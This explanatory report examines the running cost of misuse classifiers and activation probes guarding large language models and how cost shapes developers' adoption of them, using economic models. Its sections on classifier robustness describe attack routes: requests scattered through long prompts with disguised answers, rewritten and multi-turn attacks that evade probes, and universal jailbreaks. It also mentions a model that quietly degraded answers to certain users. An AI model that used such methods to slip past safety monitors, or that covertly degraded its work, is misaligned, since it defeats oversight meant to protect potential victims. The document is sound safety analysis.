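# How the cost of runtime safeguards affects whether AI developers adopt them

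## What runtime safeguards are and who decides to use them

A runtime safeguard is a system that checks the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI model in use, and blocks, flags or escalates suspected misuse. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Their developers worry most about people getting help from them with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A safeguard uses computing power on every request to the model. In the best published case, this running cost has fallen from about a quarter of the cost of serving the model to about one percent. The lower cost could lead more companies to use safeguards, depending on who can install them and what they gain from doing so.

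### One request through a guarded model

If a user uploads a compiled program to a chatbot and asks it to find a security hole and write code that exploits it, a misuse classifier examines the request before the model answers. This classifier, the most common runtime safeguard, is a model that judges whether an exchange is harmful. Typically it produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Text that the user never typed can also trigger Anthropic's classifiers. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's help page for two of its 2026 models, explains that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results.

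Developers can build such a classifier in several ways. The simplest, which the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of large AI developers) describes, is to ask an ordinary language model whether the text is harmful. A developer can also train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but usually costs less per request. The cheapest option is an activation probe, a very small classifier that adds almost no computation because it reads internal states ("activations") that a model has already computed. In the simplest version that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages those sums over the whole text. If the average exceeds the threshold, the system intervenes.

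Many companies combine these tools in a cascade, in which a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use two thresholds. Requests with a probe score below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper threshold count as attacks, and a full language model decides the rest.

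If the request passes, checks continue while the model writes its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that first judges the prompt alone, then judges the prompt and the unfinished reply together after each new batch of tokens. Including the prompt matters because a reply can look harmless without the question it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, lists a similar set of checks. Activation classifiers can stop an answer while the model is producing it, real-time scanning of certain conversations blocks unsafe outputs, and other automated systems search across conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal.

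When safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5 block a request for an exploit, the request may go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in the same conversation under a notice that the model has switched. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request. The system refuses some other requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, without passing them to another model. Other companies respond in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum mentions ending the session, sending the exchange to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to the police.

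Classifiers also block some harmless requests, an error called a false refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the week Claude Fable 5 launched, in June 2026, the system handed the question "What is protein?" to a less capable model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. A company can reduce such errors by raising the classifier's threshold for blocking, but then the classifier misses more misuse. Cybersecurity is especially difficult, as Kramár and colleagues point out, because an attacker's request looks very much like a defender's.

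### Safeguards inside the model

The exploit request could also have failed without any classifier. The developer may have removed material about writing exploits from the training data, so the model never learned how to write them. This is called data filtering. Its drawback is that much dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, a model trained without material on software attacks is little help to people who defend against them. Even if the model could write exploits, the developer may have trained it to refuse, using examples of refusals and human ratings of its answers. This is called refusal training, and nearly all chatbot users have encountered it.

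Refusal training adds no cost per request, but developers use a second system because, according to Kramár and colleagues, current training methods are not robust enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tests the model's resistance to jailbreaks separately, without the full set of production safeguards, and notes that the classifiers around the model make a successful jailbreak much harder. Developers generally combine the layers in the hope that one catches what another misses, a strategy that *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence-in-depth.

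A runtime safeguard is separate software on the machines that serve a model. This matters for adoption because whoever runs those machines can add the safeguard, adjust it or switch it off without retraining the model, and has to pay for it as long as it runs. Data filtering and refusal training happen before release, and their effects stay with the model no matter who runs it.

### Who controls the traffic

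A developer that sells access to its own model has the most control over runtime safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their leading models private, so users can reach them only through services where the developer can require checks. These services include the company's own chatbot and its API, which other firms' software uses to send requests to the model. The developer can use any kind of safeguard, including probes, which need access to the model's internals.

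A developer that releases a model's weights gives this up. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. The developer cannot see the traffic to a downloaded copy or recall the copy. Before release, it can still filter the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, though a determined user can remove much of that work. It can also publish a classifier for others to use, as Meta did with Llama Guard and Google with ShieldGemma, but people who download the model don't have to run the classifier.

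Control then passes to whoever runs the copy. This is often a host, meaning a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access, whether or not it developed the model. A host can see its customers' requests and has access to the model's internals, so in principle it could install any safeguard the original developer could have. A website that only stores model files for download is not a host in this sense, because it receives no requests to the model. If a private user runs the model at home, no outside party sees the traffic.

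A business that builds an application on somebody else's model, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant, can check its customers' requests before they reach the model and check the replies on the way back. If it rents the model through an API, it normally can't see the model's activations, so it can't use probes. The business also gets whatever safeguards the developer or host already runs, but it still makes some choices itself. For example, Anthropic does not switch blocked API requests to a weaker model by default. The business has to set that up, and until it does, its software receives only a notice of why the model stopped.

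One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5.6 and also released two open-weight models in August 2025, so whether it uses runtime safeguards depends on the model.

### What "adoption" can mean

Even for a single model, "adoption" covers three separate questions: whether the developer deploys any safeguard, how strong the safeguard is, and whether the developer keeps it.

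Whether any safeguard exists is the easiest to find out and the least informative. A crude filter on one topic would earn a yes.

A safeguard's strength depends on its threshold, the topics the classifier covers and how much of the traffic it checks. Strength varies a good deal between models from the same firm, and a survey of only whether firms have safeguards would miss this. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5 because it considers the newer model more capable in that field. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and concedes that this creates friction for harmless users. Later in 2026, OpenAI strengthened its protections again for GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* describes as the company's first model to reach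 the level of cyber capability it labels Critical.

Developers can also change a safeguard after launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a measure that quietly worsened its answers to people who seemed to be building rival frontier models. Researchers protested, and within days the company kept the restriction but changed the measure so that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic made this change because of public anger, not computing costs, and the episode shows how easily a developer can revise a runtime safeguard.

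Outsiders can seldom answer all three questions. Bengio and colleagues found in their 2026 report that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and their 2025 update concluded that companies often apply risk mitigations inconsistently. Claims about adoption therefore tend to rest on the yes-or-no question, because that is the one for which evidence is available.

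### Costs and harms: the bar downstairs

Three terms from economics make the disagreement over cost easier to state. If a bar under a block of flats plays loud music until two in the morning, the neighbours' lost sleep is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the party whose decision causes it. A soundproof door would be a fixed cost, because its price is the same however many customers come. Each further reduction in noise also tends to cost more than the last. Turning the speakers down slightly costs nothing, but getting rid of the last of the bass may mean rebuilding the ceiling. The cost of preventing one more unit of harm, here one more decibel of noise, is the marginal abatement cost. Economists more often calculate it for a ton of pollution.

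The city could impose three kinds of rule on the bar. A technology standard would require a named device or method, such as a particular door. A performance standard would require a measured result, such as a maximum noise level in the flats, and let the owner choose the method. A management-based rule would require the owner to draw up, document and follow a noise plan.

When AI is misused, the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone whose likeness appears in AI-generated intimate images. The fixed costs of building, testing and maintaining a safeguard can be large, and developers bear them even if few people use the model. OpenAI, for example, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many requests. Compute overhead grows with traffic.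 It is the extra computation a safeguard needs, as a percentage of the cost of serving the model without it. Marginal abatement cost, the cost of preventing each additional unit of harm, probably rises as a safeguard blocks more misuse. Blunt requests for a weapon are easy to catch, but well-disguised ones require more expensive checks or a stricter threshold, which increases false refusals.

Recent improvements have mostly reduced compute overhead. A probe that uses little compute still needs people to train it, test it and retrain it for each new model version.

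### Is cost what stops developers?

This report tests the claim that developers are more likely to use safety methods that cost them little. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) say that a technique is more likely to be implemented if it has a low "safety tax", by which they mean added complexity and lost capability. They assert this in passing and do not test it, though it sounds like common sense. Their paper is about a way of choosing training data, and their definition of the tax does not include running costs.

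Cunningham and colleagues come closer to providing evidence. They write that Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this made the system less viable to deploy. They are in a position to know, but they are also introducing a replacement that needs less computation, which gives them some reason to stress the old system's faults. And because they blame both computation and refusals, their account does not show that the cost of computation was decisive.

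The rival view is that cost rarely stops developers from adopting safeguards. Its best support is the account of market failures in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. A company has little to gain from preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Liability law may not supply the missing incentive, because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, which can amount to a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, a developer with no reason to install a safeguard will leave it out even when it is nearly free, while one with a strong reason, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon, will accept a 23% cost if it must.

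The two views are closer than they sound, because losing customers also costs a developer money. A developer gains from a safeguard when its own benefit outweighs all the drawbacks, including computing costs, delay and annoyed users. Those who expect cheap safeguards to spread assume that, for many developers, the computing bill is the only reason the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. If they are right, adoption should rise as that bill falls, starting with firms that were already close to adopting. If the sceptics are right, adoption should instead follow changes in the benefit, such as those caused by a new law, a scandal or a model that crosses a danger threshold.

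The leading laboratories are a poor test of whether lower costs lead developers to adopt safeguards, because their classifiers became much cheaper at about the same time as their models became much more dangerous to leave unguarded. A developer or host for whom only the cost fell would be a better test.

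## What misuse classifiers cost to run and why the cost fell

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which reported the running cost of four successive classifier systems between early 2025 and January 2026. The cost rose at first and then fell. Much of the fall came from putting a very cheap check before an expensive one, but a good part came from ordinary improvements in small models and the software that runs them.

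### Two classifiers and a 23.7% bill

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first system, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The name refers to a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers train the classifiers on a large set of example exchanges that a language model generates from the list.

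In the prototype, each classifier was as large as the model it guarded. Anthropic offered outsiders money to break it, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. For the next version, the researchers built the classifiers from a smaller model (Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet), added many more harmless examples and reset the thresholds. In automated tests, this version stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% when the model relied on its training alone. The new classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of serving the model.

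That percentage is an estimate from list prices. The researchers sampled 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of prompt and 600 tokens of reply. They counted the tokens each classifier would process, priced them at the public API rate for the model it was built on, and divided by the price of the exchange. If Anthropic earns a higher margin on one model than on another, the classifiers' true share of computation differs from this estimate. Prompts made up 97% of the text, so nearly all of the cost came from having a second model process prompts the guarded model had already processed.

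### The exchange classifier costs half as much again

Attackers found they could get past the two classifiers by scattering a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking prompt and having the model disguise its answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. These disguises also made the model perform worse, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one attack and 49% in another. Cunningham and colleagues still thought the weakness was worth fixing, since attackers could probably find disguises that reduced performance less.

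Their fix was the exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, because a Haiku-sized model now read the replies instead of a smaller one, but paid attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

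### The arithmetic of a cascade

The next system was a cascade. Its cost follows from a short formula, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) set out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier post from Anthropic. Every exchange goes through the first stage, at a cost of C₁. A share f of exchanges goes on to the second stage, at an extra cost of C₂. The average cost per exchange is therefore:

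C = C₁ + f × C₂

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so f is in practice the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. It can be fairly high without annoying users, because an escalated exchange gets a second check instead of being refused outright.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second, a stronger classifier, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1, the cascade costs an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43, per exchange. That is about 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. Making the second stage cheaper would save little, because the first stage runs on every exchange and accounts for about 77% of the cascade's cost.

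Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, and that the updated second-stage classifier, run alone, was three times cheaper than its predecessor because it used a newer small model and better serving software. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula gives 2.3. The published inputs are approximate, so the two figures don't match exactly. With either figure, more of the saving at this step came from routine engineering than from the two-stage design.

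### Why a probe is almost free

The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which brings the total cost to roughly 0.055 (0 + 0.055 × 1). This is about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report for the finished system.

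The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to compute a weighted sum, which takes two operations per activation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. If the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, a probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier has to run its own network, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Even a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

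A company may want to watch for many things at once, and *GateWatch* (2026), a paper on compact monitors, warns that running many ordinary probes becomes expensive. A hundred probes of the size above would still need less than 1% of the small classifier's operations, though memory use and delay also matter.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe performed as well as a separate classifier that cost about 2% as much to run as the guarded model. When they retrained only the guarded model's last layer as a classifier, it performed about as well as a separate one that cost 25% as much. Such small additions can work because they use what the large model has already computed about the text, while a small separate classifier has to process the text from scratch and is less capable.

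The probe in the January 2026 system was trained on labels that each cover a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several innocent paragraphs. A naive probe would learn to flag those paragraphs too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most suspicious, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. The resulting probe makes different mistakes from an ordinary classifier. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the scores of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In tests, such a pair caught more attacks than two ordinary classifiers together, even though a probe takes less compute to run than a second classifier.

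### Reading the published results

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows.

| System | Running cost (two classifiers = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
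| Probe-first system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the cost column is a share of what the old pair of classifiers cost, not of what it costs to serve the model. If the old pair added 23.7% to serving cost, the exchange classifier would add about 36%, the cascade 6.6% and the probe-first system 0.8%. This conversion is rough, because the pair in the table isn't quite the one that Sharma and colleagues priced, and the guarded models also changed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the probe-first system's added cost at roughly 1% if it ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, where the same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to serving cost.

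The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the probe-first system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the original pair, the saving is about 29-fold.

The refusal figures have a similar problem, because the two baselines come from different versions of the classifiers and different tests. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for the old pair of classifiers, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.38% is the increase that Sharma and colleagues found in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It rests on about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic described it as not statistically significant in its February 2025 announcement. The 0.073% was measured on live traffic, using a re-implementation with its own thresholds. The probe-first system also refuses somewhat more often than the cascade it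 replaced, and its clear advantage is that it uses less computation.

The newer systems appear more robust, but the counts are small. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old pair over 695,000 queries, and one in the probe-first system over 198,000. If the probe-first system were as weak as the old pair, one would expect between three and four in that many queries, and would see one or none by chance about one time in nine. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is firmer evidence that the newer designs are better. These results suggest that Anthropic cut the cost without an obvious loss of protection, but they are weaker evidence that the cheapest system is also the strongest.

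### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for requests that are harder to tell apart. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a single layer halfway through the model and cover only the prompt, not the reply.

The simplest probe, which averages its scores over the whole text, missed 99% of attacks that the researchers buried in long prompts full of computer code. A hundred suspicious tokens among several hundred thousand harmless ones hardly change the average. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. The probe the researchers eventually chose, which scores the text in windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3%.

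Keeping the highest score makes false positives more likely on long prompts, because they contain more harmless passages that might score high. One variant flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, though the chosen probe flagged only about 1%. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also gave good results, but it made training 22 times as expensive. That is a fixed cost and doesn't appear in any figure for compute overhead.

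With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, Google's cascade made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the cascade formula implies that it passes about 2% of requests to Flash. The researchers also describe a setting that passes on 8%, which would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash on every request. The claim of fewer errors deserves some caution because the error score counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the methods' margins of uncertainty overlap. Still, Google found the results good enough to use probes in the public versions of Gemini.

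The probe did better than the language model, Flash, on some kinds of attack and worse on others. Both missed about 9% of short, plain attacks. The probe missed fewer attacks that used known jailbreak templates (2% against 9%) and wrongly flagged fewer legitimate security questions (7% against 14%). But it missed more of the attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose (42% against 21%), and about twice as many that built up over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, and cite work arguing that this weakness may be impossible to fix.

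Google's results are less encouraging than Anthropic's, but differences between the two tests could explain the gap. Anthropic's system covers weapons, and few users have innocent questions about weapons that resemble dangerous ones. Its probe uses every layer of the model and monitors the reply as it is generated. Google's system classifies the prompt alone, and it covers cybersecurity, which is a harder field. A 1% overhead for a weapons classifier therefore doesn't show that equally good protection against cyberattacks would also have a 1% overhead.

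### What companies report paying

Companies have reported higher costs in deployed systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that classifiers against biological weapons accounted for close to 5% of total inference costs (the cost of running the model) for some models, which cuts into the company's margins. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports up to 16% of total compute in some launches.

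Amodei's 5% and the 1% in Anthropic's own research probably differ because of timing. The probe-first system ran on Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a classifier scores live requests without acting on the scores. Many Claude models were probably still using older classifiers in January, and the rough conversion above puts the two-stage cascade at 6.6%. Model size also matters, because a classifier that costs the same to run on every model adds a larger share to the cost of a cheap one, and Amodei was describing the models where the share was high.

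OpenAI's 16% figure is for a different kind of check. Its Safety Reasoner is a language model that reads a written policy, reasons about the content step by step and then gives a verdict. The model has to generate all of that reasoning as text. When Sharma and colleagues tried a pair of classifiers that reason before answering, the two together generated about 480 tokens per exchange, compared with about 600 in the reply itself. Their trained classifiers needed at most one token each. The extra computation gives OpenAI flexibility, because its staff can rewrite a policy and apply it faster than they could retrain a classifier.

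The way OpenAI uses its Safety Reasoner also raises its figure. The company often launches a model under strict policies, checks heavily at first and relaxes later, so 16% looks like a peak rather than an average. The Safety Reasoner also checks images and video, including output from the video generator Sora 2, while they are being generated. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs the Safety Reasoner less by using a cascade, in which small classifiers find content on the topic and pass only that content on. OpenAI has also released an open-weight version of the tool.

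The percentages may also have different bases. If OpenAI's "total compute" includes the safety checks, a 16% share means a compute overhead of 16/84, or 19%, which is close to Anthropic's first-generation figure. The compute overhead of runtime safeguards has fallen a long way for one kind of classifier, but a company that wants a slower, more flexible check can still have about the same overhead as Anthropic did at the start of 2025.

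Even one percentage point of classifier overhead can cost a large developer millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group, infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. An overhead of 1% of that would be $27 million a year, 5% would be $135 million and 23.7% would be $640 million. These sums overstate what Anthropic paid, because its classifiers didn't cover every model.

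Evidence from later in 2026 is less direct. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it also offered vetted customers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. The Hacker News (2026) reports the same price for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. This is consistent with the safeguards costing little to run but doesn't prove it, because prices depend on more than running costs.

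Interruptions seem to have become more common with Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to the weaker model. Nearly 5% of sessions may therefore have done so, whereas the probe-first system had refused one request in 2,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and some of the flagged requests may have been real misuse. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more areas, including cyberattacks, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Still, the figures suggest that safeguards continue to inconvenience users even though the computation costs less.

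### Whether cheap checks are easier to beat

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that robustness rose steadily with size. A cascade saves compute by running a large classifier only on requests that a smaller one flags, but an attacker who gets a harmful request past the first classifier also avoids the second.

Anthropic's researchers have taken different views of how well probes resist attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that a probe might hold up worse than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because it sits inside the model the attacker is manipulating. They had tested their own probe only on attacks aimed at other systems. Anthropic later argued that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The later view is consistent with the 1,700 hours of attacks on the probe-first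 system, which turned up only one high-risk vulnerability. But Google's rewritten attacks got past the probe twice as often as they got past Flash, which supports the earlier warning.

Bounty programmes may also miss the most capable attackers. No participant in the programme for the two-stage cascade found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Random hardware variation is a much smaller worry. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that varying the numerical precision and the number of requests a server handles together changed fewer than one in a thousand probe verdicts on prompts.

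A developer that doubts its probe can lower the threshold for escalation. Doubling the escalated share from 5.5% to 11% would double the running cost to about 2% of serving cost, by the rough conversion used here, which is still a small fraction of the original 23.7%. The lower threshold would catch more of the attacks that the probe scores as slightly suspicious, but it wouldn't stop attacks that the second classifier also misses.

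## When a developer gains from deploying a safeguard

A company that cares only about profit will not pay even 1% of its serving cost for a classifier unless it gets something back. Most of the benefit of stopping a weapons attack goes to the people who would have been its victims. The company's share is the fines, lawsuits and lost business it avoids.

### The deployment inequality

For such a company, a safeguard is worth deploying in a given year if:

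B > F + cS + R

B is the private benefit, meaning the penalties, liability and lost customers that the company avoids by having the safeguard. F is the fixed cost. S is what the company spends on serving the model without the safeguard and c is the compute overhead, so cS is the safeguard's yearly computing bill. R is the revenue lost to false refusals. (Strictly, R should be lost profit, since a company that turns away a request also saves the cost of answering it.)

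Compute overhead is the best measured of these terms, at about 1% to 24% for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Developers publish much less about fixed costs, but OpenAI used 700,000 A100-hours to search for jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, excluding salaries, for one kind of test. Developers also incur some of the fixed cost again with every new model, because probes need retraining.

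A single false refusal costs a developer very little. If a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests and loses the same share of revenue, it loses $1 million a year. It loses far more if refusals annoy customers enough to leave. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Losing ten of them would reduce yearly revenue by at least $10 million, which is as much as a 1% overhead would add to $1 billion in serving costs.

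The private benefit is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on the chance of a disaster as well as its cost. If a misuse scandal would cost a company $1 billion, a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of one from 3% to 1% is worth $20 million a year to the company. In practice, both the cost and the probabilities are guesses. Criminals and spies have already used AI in cyberattacks, but as of January 2026 Amodei knew of no biological attack that had involved a language model, so there was no track record for estimating the odds of one.

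The private benefit, B, is also limited by what the company is worth, because its owners can't lose more than that. Amodei thinks a biological attack could kill millions of people, and no company could pay compensation on that scale. Once the damage exceeds the company's value, a worse disaster doesn't increase B.

### One safeguard, two companies

The fall in compute overhead matters far more to a large company than to a small one. The illustrative figures below use a fixed cost of $2 million a year for both companies and exclude false refusals.

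| | Company spending $1 billion a year on serving | Company spending $1 million a year on serving |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard cost at 23.7% overhead | $239 million | $2.24 million |
| Safeguard cost at 1% overhead | $12 million | $2.01 million |
| Reduction | 95% | 10% |

If a scandal would cost the large company $1 billion, the older safeguard pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of a scandal by 24 percentage points. Few companies face a chance that high to begin with. The newer safeguard needs to cut the chance by only 1.2 points, which a company could easily believe it does.

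The small company would still have to spend twice as much on the safeguard as on serving its model. If the business is worth $5 million, the safeguard would have to cut the yearly chance of ruin by 40 percentage points to be worth deploying, compared with 45 before the overhead fell. This company needs a lower fixed cost. Amodei suggests that companies might share advances in classifier efficiency, but that would help the small company only if it also reduced the work of building and testing the safeguard.

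At a 23.7% overhead, a safeguard's computing cost exceeds its $2 million fixed engineering cost for any company that spends more than $8.4 million a year on serving. At a 1% overhead, that threshold is $200 million. Reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 1% therefore makes engineering the larger expense for companies that spend between those two amounts.

In practice, the two companies would have different fixed costs. The large one attracts more attackers and would probably spend well over $2 million, while the small one might use a cruder safeguard. If that safeguard cost $100,000, the small company would be much better off, but compute overhead would still be a minor part of its decision.

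### A price on harm and a limit on harm

Environmental economists have studied a version of this problem for decades, with factories in place of AI developers. In a simple form of their model, a firm chooses how much harm, q, to prevent. Its marginal abatement cost is a × q, so each unit costs more to prevent than the last, and preventing q units costs aq²/2 in total. A better technology lowers a from a₀ to a₁.

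Suppose the government charges the firm a price t for each unit of harm it causes. The firm prevents harm until the next unit would cost as much as the charge, which happens when q = t/a. It then avoids charges of t²/a and spends t²/2a on prevention, so it comes out ahead by t²/2a. The better technology is therefore worth:

(t²/2) × (1/a₁ − 1/a₀)

If t is zero, the technology is worth nothing to the firm, however cheap it is.

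Now suppose the government instead orders the firm to prevent at least q̄ units, and the firm would not otherwise have prevented that many. Its costs fall from a₀q̄²/2 to a₁q̄²/2, so the technology is worth:

(a₀ − a₁) × q̄²/2

In both cases the firm adopts the technology if its value exceeds the fixed cost of installing it. These conditions simplify those in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005), a survey of the theory.

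Suppose a new technology cuts a, the amount by which the cost of preventing one more unit rises with each unit prevented, from $4 to $1. Under a charge of $8 per unit, the firm goes from preventing 2 units to preventing 8, and gains $24. If it is instead ordered to prevent 2 units, with no charge, it gains only $6 because it has no reason to prevent more than required. If the technology costs $10 to install, the firm adopts it under the charge but not under the order. Tightening the order to 3 units raises the gain to $13.50, which is enough for the firm to adopt. Halving the charge to $4 cuts the gain from $24 to $6, which is less than the installation cost, so the firm no longer adopts.

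Liability works roughly like the charge, because an AI developer expects to pay more when its system contributes to more harm. Lost customers can have the same effect. A rule that a system must block a given share of test attacks would work like the order. A developer that faces none of these pressures gains nothing from a cheaper safeguard, as the sceptics argue. But where some pressure already exists, the model supports the view that cheap safeguards will spread, because a lower a makes adopting them more valuable.

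Economists have disagreed about which kind of pressure works best. In *Innovation in pollution control*, Downing and White (1986) compared pollution fees, subsidies, tradable permits and direct regulation. They found that if the regulator doesn't react to a new technology, direct regulation leaves pollution too high. A fee or subsidy leaves it too low, so firms spend more on the last units of clean-up than those units are worth to society. If the regulator adjusts properly, all four policies lead to the right amount of pollution.

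Milliman and Prince (1989) ranked the policies by how much a whole industry would save if every firm adopted the new technology. As Requate recounts, auctioned permits came first, then taxes and subsidies, with free permits and fixed emission standards last. Requate and Unold (2003) objected that each firm decides based on its own savings, not the industry's. When other firms adopt a cleaner technology, they need fewer permits, so the price of permits falls and a firm that hasn't adopted can cheaply buy permits instead. Under a tax, the price of emitting doesn't fall when other firms adopt.

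Requate also corrects the low ranking of fixed standards. If all firms are alike, either all of them adopt under a standard or none do, depending on how strict it is, so a strict standard can do better than permits. AI misuse has no permit market, but the objection to industry-wide totals still applies, because AI developers as a group could gain from safeguards that each would rather leave to the others.

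### When the last unit gets more expensive

The model assumes that a better technology lowers the cost of every unit of prevention. Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe (2008), in *On the Impact of Innovation on the Marginal Abatement Cost Curve*, showed that this holds reliably only for end-of-pipe technology, such as a chimney scrubber that cleans smoke after the factory has produced it. They also found that technology that reduces emissions per unit of energy lowers marginal cost when the emission limit is loose but raises it when the limit is tight. If each unit of energy emits half as much, a firm that can only cut emissions further by using less energy has to give up twice as much energy to cut another ton, and loses more output.

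This can weaken the effect of a price on pollution. In *Environmental regulation and pollution abatement under incremental innovation*, Belloc and Bimonte (2025) give an example in which a firm under a carbon tax adopts a cleaner technology and ends up polluting more than it would have with the old one. They think the problem comes partly from treating adoption as all or nothing. A large factory can add scrubbers one at a time, for example, and in their model a firm that can adopt in steps pollutes less.

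Murty and Nagpal (2023) argue in *On the impact of technological change* that a cleaner technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower abatement costs. They estimate that marginal abatement cost in India's coal-fired power sector rose 14.5% between 2010 and 2015, and that technological change caused about half of the rise. But most of the plants became dirtier over those years, so the estimate does not show that clean technology made abatement more expensive.

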